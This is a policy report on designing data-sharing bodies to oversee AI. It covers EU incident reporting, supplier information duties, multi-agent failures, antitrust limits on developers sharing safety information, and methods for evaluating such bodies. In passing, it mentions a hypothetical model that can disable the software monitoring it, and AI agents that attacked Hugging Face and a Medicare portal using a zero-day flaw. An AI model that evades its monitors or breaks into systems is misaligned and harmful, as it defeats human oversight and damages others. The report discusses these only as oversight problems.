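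Progress since 2024 has been uneven. By July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed a reporting law for developers of the most advanced models that September. But the EU has moved away from comparable monitoring data. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and the Commission was supposed to set a compulsory template for their monitoring plans. This year's amendments replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027. Each provider can suit its plan to its own organisation, but one may count successful appeals while another counts only software crashes.

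### Information from suppliers

The provider of a high-risk AI system may know little about the system's components. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), written for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, examines how the provider could get the information it needs. Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, which all have an interest in the rules, were among the members that supported or commented on the centre's project.

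Article 25 of the AI Act requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The duty takes effect with the other high-risk rules. Under this year's amendments, breaking it can then lead to fines.

Contracts suit simple cases, such as a hospital software company buying one model from one developer, but Schnurr describes much more complicated ones. A financial adviser made of AI agents might use separate agents to analyse data, choose trades, carry them out and assess risk, each with its own model. It might also consult a search engine. The search company would have no written agreement with the adviser's provider and might not even know that a high-risk system was using its service. Risks can also arise from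 how the agents interact, so a supplier could miss them even if it described its own model perfectly.

Schnurr warns that uncertainty about these duties may make suppliers reluctant to serve high-risk uses, including medical ones where AI could do much good. He suggests flexible guidance with worked examples. The Act also lets the AI Office publish voluntary contract terms.

A data-sharing body could do part of this work with fewer agreements. If 50 providers each relied on the same five suppliers, they would need 250 agreements about information. Each supplier could instead lodge one standard file with an intermediary, which would let each provider see the parts it needed. The intermediary could also warn all 50 providers when a supplier found a fault. Providers would still need contracts for technical help specific to their own products. This sharing would help overseers only if they could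 see the files too, because under Article 25 the information goes to the provider.

### Agents that deal with each other

Neither incident reports nor supplier files would fully explain what happened when agents from two organisations misled each other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, sort such interactions by how much common governance the organisations have:

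- One organisation runs every agent, as in an insurer's internal system for processing claims, and can change any of them.
- Several organisations use a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, under agreed rules.
- Agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

Suppose a supermarket's AI purchasing agent and a farm's AI sales agent agree on an order of 10,000 crates of lettuce, ten times what the supermarket needs. Each company's log shows its own agent responding reasonably to the other's offer or request. Only someone with both logs could see that each agent had mistaken the other's guess for a firm figure.

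Reid and colleagues draw distinctions that suggest where a data-sharing scheme could work, though they do not design one. A marketplace could require both companies to log each transaction under the same number, then examine the combined record and suspend a faulty agent. On the open internet, an investigator would first have to find out whose agent it was. Stein and colleagues recommend that agents carry identifiers showing which developer is accountable, but this would help only if most agents there used them.

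A data-sharing body would also have to deal with failures in which the people behind the agents break agreed rules, which the Australian report does not cover. A company whose agent had caused a costly mistake would be tempted to edit its log, so the marketplace might need to receive the records as the agents produced them.

### Regulators together, or one agency

Regulators often see different parts of the same AI problem. For example, banks already report major computer failures under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, they would also have to report an incident under the AI Act only if it involved fundamental rights, such as discrimination in lending. If one faulty update both crashed a bank's systems and led to unfair loan refusals, the two reports could describe different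 consequences of the same fault.

The amended AI Act makes it easier to bring such evidence together. Bodies that enforce rights such as non-discrimination can now ask the authority supervising an AI system for documentation in a machine-readable format. The authority must give them access and, if necessary, get the documents from the company. An equality body investigating a recruitment program would no longer depend on what rejected applicants could find out. It would still have to know that the program existed, and if it asked about one employer at a time, it could miss the same bias at other employers.

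Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could combine sector regulators' records of AI incidents. This may be the cheapest way to start a data-sharing body, because hospitals and banks would keep reporting to regulators they already know. Each regulator could send a short record with the model's name and version, the type of failure and the number of people affected. A central unit would look for matches between the records and report them to the regulators, who would decide what to do under their own laws.

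A European AI agency would go further. Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) explored the idea in *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, before the EU adopted the AI Act. The AI Office has since taken on many of the tasks such an agency might have had, but it is part of the Commission, which also promotes the use of AI and negotiates with foreign governments over technology. An agency with its own board might be less exposed to political pressure when investigating a large American developer.

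A new agency would also take years to set up, and would face the same limits on its discretion as the agency that Graef and Prüfer proposed. The stronger reason for an agency may be technical. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, points out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. A permanent technical unit could do that, either in a new agency or in the AI Office.

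### What developers tell each other

The largest developers already share some safety information without any regulator. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempted attacks on them, and worrying capabilities.

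Companies have most to gain from each other on these subjects. If criminals find a phrase that makes one chatbot explain how to build a weapon, they will probably try it on the others within hours. A company that warns its rivals can expect warnings in return. But the arrangement covers developers, not the hospitals and employers that use their models, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much the members share. A developer also has less reason to tell its rivals that its own agent broke into someone's computers than to warn them about such a phrase.

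American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, adds to their caution. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

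In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance without an exemption seems sensible for sharing technical warnings. A description of a security flaw doesn't reveal anything about prices or release dates to rivals, so regulators could probably say in advance that sharing it is lawful.

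### Would a public intermediary make sharing safer?

A public intermediary could reduce the legal risk further. Each company would send its reports to the intermediary and never discuss them with its competitors. The intermediary would remove commercial details and send out a warning. If a law required the reports, a company that filed one would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with a rival.

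Suppose a developer discovers that its unreleased model can disable the software that monitors it. The full report would reveal what the model can do and when the company plans to release it. The intermediary could tell other developers only how to test for the problem. MITRE already does something similar for American airlines.

There are so few leading AI developers that the intermediary would have to take more care to protect their identities than a body that pools data from many airlines. Even if it withheld figures based on very small groups, as the European aviation pool apparently does, an expert might recognise a model from the way it failed. Technical warnings would therefore be safer to share than statistics. Competition authorities would also need to make sure that companies did not use their reports to signal their plans to each other.

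An intermediary would help much less with the agreement at issue in the lawsuit. If the leading developers all promised to delay their next models, they would be limiting competition however they exchanged those promises. Only a government could safely impose such a delay, perhaps using evidence the intermediary had collected. A public intermediary would make it easier for companies to share facts about safety, but it would not protect them from legal liability if they acted on those facts together.

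### Secrets, security and paperwork

Companies have reasonable objections to sharing more data. A report on how an agent failed may include its instructions, the design of the software around it and the customer's data. The AI Act protects business secrets in several places, and the AI Office must respect them when it publishes a decision. Still, a company cannot take back a secret once an official has leaked it. A data-sharing body could reduce this risk by asking for test results before code, and by having its staff examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises.

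Security is harder to deal with. Stein and colleagues warn that collected reports could teach criminals how to misuse AI. Faisal writes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a "zero-day" flaw, one that the software's maker did not yet know about. A report filed before the maker had fixed such a flaw would be very useful to a hacker, and a store of hundreds of these reports would be an obvious target. The breach of the Medicare portal shows that governments' own systems are not safe from AI agents. The body could tell the maker first, keep the technical details separate from the general database, and leave them out of the shared version until the flaw was fixed. Until then, it would be less useful as an early warning system.

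Duplicated reporting takes up experts' time when a company most needs them to fix the problem. If an AI system at a bank exposed customers' records, the bank might have to notify its financial supervisor and the data protection authority, while the system's provider considered whether the AI Act also applied. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) asked companies for examples of overlaps with other rules. Exempting some incidents, as the Act does for banks, reduces paperwork but leaves gaps in the AI authorities' records. A single form sent to every responsible authority would avoid both the duplication and the gaps, provided the authorities could agree on its contents.

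### Are the existing authorities enough?

The AI Office can already demand information, inspect companies and impose fines, and the incidents of 2026 give some support to the view that no other body is needed. The Office learned of the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI, knew of the RubyGems incident without a formal report, and asked for more when the companies' documents were inadequate. A new body would need staff with the same rare skills and might weaken the Office by hiring them away.

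The AI Office has mainly asked about incidents after they became known. It has no steady supply of ordinary records that would reveal a pattern nobody had noticed, such as many employers' software rejecting the same kinds of applicant. A unit of the AI Office could collect such records. The law would need to require companies to supply them in a common format, and the unit would need permission to share its findings with other regulators. Without that requirement and permission, a separate agency would have the same gaps in its data as the AI Office has now.

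National authorities also need attention, because most employers, hospitals and public offices that use AI will answer to them. The July regulation lists delays in setting up these authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. It also says the AI Office should have adequate resources, but sets no budget or staffing level.

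## How to tell whether a data-sharing body works

Nobody has yet tested any of the seven arrangements in a way that could show whether it reduces harm from AI, but the evidence is better for some than for others.

| | Purpose | Compulsory or voluntary | Who runs the technical system | Who can punish | What it reveals about AI | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Data Sharing Agency (2021 proposal) | Competition | Compulsory | An EU agency | Not specified | Models that rivals train in the pool | None, as nobody has built it |
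| Google's search data in the EU | Competition | Compulsory | Google | European Commission | What users saw, including AI summaries | Weak: the first dataset failed and the new rules are untried |
| US Technical Committee | Competition | Compulsory | Google, under inspection | The judge | Google's code and algorithms | Too early, with one hopeful precedent at Microsoft |
| Findata | Research, planning and supervision | Compulsory once a permit exists | Findata and approved operators | Findata, by withdrawing permits | Who trains models on which records | Fair that people use the data, none on AI oversight |
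| Aviation safety data | Learning | Voluntary pools, compulsory EU reports | MITRE in the US, a contractor in Europe | Regulators, but not with pooled data | Nothing directly, though flight data resembles AI logs | Fair for spotting hazards, weak for preventing accidents |
| Drivers and researchers examining platforms | Oversight from outside | Voluntary for drivers, compulsory for companies | Worker Info Exchange for drivers, platforms for researchers | Regulators and courts | Effects on pay and, in principle, platforms' internal data | Fair for drivers' findings, none yet for researchers' access to internal data |
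| AI incident reports in the EU | Oversight | Compulsory | AI Office and national authorities | The same authorities | Serious failures, after they happen | Too early |

The most important difference seems to be whether the supplier benefits from sharing. Airlines benefit from sharing, and they send usable data with little compulsion. Google and Uber lose out when they share, and the data they first sent under legal compulsion was incomplete or hard to use. An employer with a faulty AI system is in much the same position as Google, so a body that oversees employers would have to check the data they send.

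It also matters who holds the unfiltered data. Findata and MITRE hold it themselves, so they know what they have removed, while the European Commission depends on Google for samples.

Finally, the people who discover a problem often cannot order a correction, as Worker Info Exchange found. Giving one organisation both jobs does not ensure that problems are corrected, as the FAA's inaction over the helicopter route near Washington showed.

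### Four stages to measure

A data-sharing body, such as one that collects records from employers who use CV-screening software, can do well at one stage of its work and fail at the next.

| Stage | Success would mean | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Data arrives | The records are complete and on time | Share of a random sample of applications that appear in the employer's files |
| Someone uses it | Investigators answer questions they could not answer before | Number of findings that relied on the data, and the days each one took |
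| Organisations change their conduct | Employers or suppliers correct the faults | Share of findings that lead to a correction within six months, confirmed by a new test |
| Harm falls | The software wrongly rejects fewer people | Wrongful rejections per 10,000 applicants, measured the same way before and after |

An employer could send tidy files every month but leave out the awkward cases. To check, the body could ask 200 applicants for their application numbers and look for those numbers in the files. If it found only 170, about 15% of the records would be missing.

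For the US Google case, Arnao and colleagues suggest recording when each rival first has contact with Google, when an agreement is proposed, when it is signed and when data starts to flow. A long wait for the proposal would point to Google, but either side could be responsible for a long wait before signing. Each time rivals requalify, they would also report whether they had used the data and what had got in their way, to distinguish "access on paper" from real use.

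Changes in conduct are harder to verify. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk warnings that the companies involved gave investors in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Only 1% of the incidents led a company to make an incident-specific revision to its warning. Even a revised warning doesn't show that the company changed its conduct. A better indicator would be a change to the system or to how staff use it, followed by a test of whether the fault has gone.

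Some companies in the study did make such changes. Cruise, which ran driverless taxis, recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in 2023. But Allmendinger and colleagues attribute these changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to the filings. Stein and colleagues draw a similar lesson from healthcare, where incident reporting works best when standard corrective actions follow.

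To measure harm, experienced recruiters could reassess a random sample of rejected CVs without seeing the software's scores. They would sometimes disagree about who deserved an interview, but if they used the same method before and after the body opened, a change in the share of rejections they judged wrong would still be informative.

The success rates at each stage multiply. Suppose 80% of harmful patterns are visible in the data that employers send, analysts notice half of those, and employers correct 30% of the patterns analysts notice. The body gets 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 12% of harmful patterns corrected. Complete data would raise this only to 15%, while doubling the share that employers correct would raise it to 24%. A body that measured only how many records it received could easily focus on collecting data when it should focus on getting employers to make corrections.

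### Why counting reports misleads

The number of reported incidents is the easiest figure to collect, but it is one of the least reliable because it depends on how many incidents companies report as well as how many occur. Suppose that after a body opens, incidents fall from 100 a year to 80, while the share that companies report rises from 20% to 60%. Reports would rise from 20 to 48, and the body would appear to have made things much worse even though incidents had fallen by a fifth.

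The error can also make the body look more effective than it is. If incidents rise from 100 to 150 while companies that fear punishment cut the share they report from 40% to 20%, reports fall from 40 to 30.

Companies' willingness to disclose can change this much. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned investors about the type of harm involved in an AI incident, either before it or soon after. For incidents in which AI discriminated against groups of people or produced toxic content about them, companies had done so in about 15% of cases before 2024 and 97% since. Much of that rise came from what companies chose to write after ChatGPT's release, so anyone who judged the danger by the number of warnings would have overestimated how much it had grown.

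Public incident databases depend on journalists, which is a different weakness. In their filings, the companies themselves had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), so many harms go unreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. A lower bound can show that a problem exists, but not whether it is shrinking.

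### Estimating what nobody reported

Two independent reporting channels can give an estimate of the true total. Suppose employers report 60 wrongful rejections to the body, applicants report 40 to a complaints office, and 12 cases appear in both sets. Employers therefore reported 12 of the 40 cases that applicants knew about, or 30%. If they reported 30% of all cases, their 60 reports imply a total of about 200. In general,

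N = A × B / M

where A and B are the numbers of reports in the two channels, M is the number in both, and N is the estimated total. The two channels recorded 88 different cases between them, so about 112 went unreported. With only 12 matches the estimate is rough, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 140 to 320.

Epidemiologists call this method capture–recapture. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* applies it to two registers with 70,063 and 44,075 work injuries, of which 31,189 were in both. The simple formula gives an estimate of about 16,000 injuries in neither register. After adjusting for workers' sex, age and country of birth, the researchers estimated about 13,500.

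In *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study of deaths at work, estimates from two registers agreed with the number of deaths that researchers found by searching four. This was a favourable test of the method, because deaths are harder to overlook than wrongful rejections by software, and the victims are easier to identify.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four conditions for the method: the sources are independent, researchers can match cases correctly, every case has the same chance of being recorded, and nobody enters or leaves the population during the study. Most of these could fail for AI, and the example with 200 true cases shows how much that would matter:

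- A newspaper story prompts employers and applicants to report the same cases, so 24 are in both channels. The estimate falls to 100.
- Employers quietly settle with anyone who complains and do not report those cases, so only 6 are in both. The estimate rises to 400.
- The body removes names so thoroughly that it recognises only 8 of the 12 matches. The estimate rises to 300.
- Another 300 people were wrongly rejected, but neither they nor their employers ever suspected it. The true total is now 500, and the estimate is still 200.

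A third channel helps with the first two problems. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three, because the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis are often the ones who notify the other registers. A shared case number would help with matching and would reveal less than a name. But adding channels will not uncover failures that everybody overlooks, which may be the most common kind in automated decisions. Finding those requires examining a random sample of decisions that nobody complained about.

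The AI Act will in effect create two channels, as companies report serious incidents to the authorities and journalists report some of them to the public. These channels are unlikely to be independent, because a company has little to lose by reporting a failure that is already in the news. The overlap between them would therefore be too large, and the estimate of total incidents too low.

### Why rare harms take years to measure

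Even perfect counts vary by chance. If a industry would have 50 serious AI incidents a year without a data-sharing body and 40 with one, a single good year proves little. Suppose researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that does not exist and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which are the usual standards. They need roughly

years on each side = 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

where a and b are the average numbers of incidents a year without and with the body. For 50 and 40, this gives 7.85 × 90 / 100, or about seven years of data before the body opens and seven after. Few AI products will last that long.

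The formula also assumes that incidents happen independently. If one faulty update causes 20 incidents in a day, the yearly totals will vary more and the wait will be longer.

Including more organisations helps a great deal. With ten times as many incidents, the comparison would be between 500 and 400, and the researchers would need only about eight and a half months on each side. This is a good reason to pool data across countries. Researchers could also count a more frequent event that tends to precede serious harm, such as staff having to reverse a decision, but that event may become less common while serious harm does not.

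Even a large study can leave the size of an effect uncertain. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors chose at random with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that they did not choose. Injury rates fell by an estimated 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1% to 17.7%. A government might judge inspections worth their cost if the true reduction were 17.7%, but not if it were 2.1%.

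### Starting in different places at different times

If a data-sharing body opens in some countries first, the others show what would have happened without it. Evaluators can compare only with the period before it opened if it starts everywhere on the same day.

*Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2011) used this approach to study two EU directives, one on insider trading and market manipulation and the other on what companies must disclose. The 26 countries in the study had to adopt both, but their legislatures worked at different speeds, so the rules took effect at different times over two to three years. Market liquidity, which is roughly how cheaply and easily investors can trade shares, rose by about 10% when each directive took effect.

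They also looked for other explanations. Liquidity had not been unusually high in the year before the rules started, and earlier changes in it did not predict which countries would act first. In Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom, they compared shares on regulated markets with similar shares on markets that the directives affected less or not at all.

A data-sharing body would not necessarily offer the same opportunity. The AI Act and the European Health Data Space are regulations, which apply directly in every member state without each country passing its own version. Some national authorities will start work late, but a late start may be a sign of weak administration, which would make a comparison with countries that started on time unfair.

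The EU could create a fairer comparison by opening a new scheme in nine countries a year for three years, in random order. One serious objection is that people in the last group would have to wait for any protection. That objection would be weaker if the EU lacked the staff to start everywhere at once.

The AI Act already has an accidental eight-month gap between when its rules start to apply to uses such as CV screening and when they start to apply to AI in products such as lifts. Comparing the two groups is unlikely to reveal much, because they have little in common and eight months is too short to count rare incidents.

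### Assigning auditors by lot

The best experiment on auditing comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) describes how the researchers worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central fund. An independent agency repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors who reported accurately earned more. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

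Under the old system, audit reports were 29 percentage points more likely than the repeat measurements to show that a plant met the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 points, or about four-fifths. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors. The plants responded by polluting less.

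Under Gujarat's old rules, plants could shop for a lenient auditor, and many paid less than a proper audit would have cost. This was possible even though auditors needed a certificate, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Companies that receive Google's search data under the Digital Markets Act will also hire their own auditors, so the Gujarat results are a reason for concern. The Commission could assign auditors by lot, but there may be too few recipients for a useful experiment. A body that oversaw several hundred employers could run an experiment to test whether random assignment, central payment and repeat checks worked together. It would need more groups to find out how much each measure contributed.

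Random selection can send inspectors to places with few problems. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied American inspections that the federal workplace safety agency had partly allocated at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years. The agency could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing the workplaces where inspections would help most. But the random inspections made it possible to identify those workplaces, so a new body might reasonably begin with random audits and later keep only a small share of them.

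### Planting cases with a known answer

An evaluator can also test the body by giving it a problem whose answer the evaluator already knows. In New York City, Local Law 144 requires bias audits of AI hiring tools. State auditors checked the city's enforcement, partly by making test calls to see how a complaint would be handled. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by a technology vendor, reports that only 3 of 12 calls reached the right place. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17. They called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

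A data-sharing body could also let an outside evaluator add artificial faults to copies of its data. In one copy, the software might reject applicants over 55 twice as often as equally qualified younger ones. If its analysts found 14 of 20 such faults, their detection rate would be 70%, though with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere between about 46% and 88%.

This avoids the main weakness of capture–recapture, because the evaluator knows how many faults there are. However, it works only for faults the evaluator can imagine, and analysts who know a test is coming may be more careful than usual. The evaluator would also have to keep the false records out of the real pool.

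### An agency or a network?

Graef and Prüfer choose between an EU agency and a network of national authorities by reasoning about expertise, cost and capture. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) reason about the same factors in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* and prefer a hybrid in which the Commission shares the work with one or more EU agencies. Research on banks has compared central and local supervisors directly.

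In 2014 the European Central Bank took over supervision of large banks in the euro area, while national authorities continued to supervise smaller ones. In *Supranational Supervision*, Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) studied German companies that borrowed from both kinds of bank. Both banks were judging the same borrower under the same rules, so a change in the gap between their assessments probably came from the change of supervisor.

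The central supervisor was stricter. Banks give each loan a risk weight, which determines how much capital they must hold against it, and the large banks' weights rose by about 7 percentage points relative to the small banks'. Before the change, the large banks had reported lower weights for the same borrowers despite higher losses, which suggests that the national authority had favoured them. Across the euro area, central teams with fewer local members were stricter even towards other large banks.

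But the central supervisor also seems to have known less. The large banks' estimates became worse at separating safe borrowers from risky ones, at least among the less risky loans. Large banks also cut lending to the same companies by about 10% more than small banks did, and risky borrowers moved towards the small banks. If an EU body supervised only the largest users of AI, the riskiest uses might similarly move to smaller organisations. Evaluators who ignored those organisations would mistake the move for an improvement.

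The American system allows an even closer comparison, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same banks at intervals set by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors seem to have been more lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. The study found no sign that hopes of a job in banking made them lenient. Graef and Prüfer recommend a waiting period before officials can join the industry, to guard against capture, but it would not have prevented this leniency.

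The EU could copy the rotation by having the AI Office and a national authority take turns examining the same AI suppliers every 18 months, under the same rules and in random order. If one regularly found twice as many faults, repeat tests could show whether it was more thorough or just harsher.

### Why a scheme that works in one place may fail in another

The same rules work better in some countries than in others. Christensen and colleagues found that the two directives had the largest effect in countries that already regulated well and enforced the new rules strictly. Where earlier regulation was poor and enforcement weak, liquidity did not improve, so the gap between countries grew. State capacity could limit a data-sharing body in the same way. Finland already had good national registers and a health data law when it began preparing for the EU system, so success there would be a poor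 guide to what a country without them could achieve in its first few years.

Novelli and colleagues suggest that a country could put AI specialists in a "competence center" inside a regulator that already has AI expertise, such as a banking authority. This could be quicker than founding a new agency, but the center would still have to recruit scarce technical staff. Researchers comparing countries should therefore record the number and skills of each authority's staff, as well as the relevant law.

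A scheme that works well with a few large developers may get much poorer information from thousands of hospitals and employers. Five companies accounted for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings. That is a weak reason for a body to concentrate on a few large companies, because 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents they collected involved no company that files with the US regulator, and news coverage favours large, English-speaking companies. Companies were also less prepared for failures in systems they had bought. They had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 58% of incidents when they had only supplied the AI system, but in 24% when they had only used it.

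The power to compel is hard to copy in part. In Gujarat, the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and plants reduced pollution only where readings were high enough to make costly penalties likely. Auditors lied most about the pollutants most likely to bring a penalty. A country that adopted the independent audits without the penalties might get honest reports but no change in behaviour. Adopting only the penalties might lead to more dishonest reports.

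Trust affects who reports and therefore whose problems a body learns about. The Swedish study estimated that 22.6% of injuries among workers in insecure jobs went unreported, compared with 15% among those in standard employment. Airline pilots usually have secure jobs, strong unions and legal protection when they report a mistake, but a temporary clerk who thinks the benefits office's software is unfair may have none of these. A trial that included only permanent staff would probably overestimate how much the body could learn from other workers.
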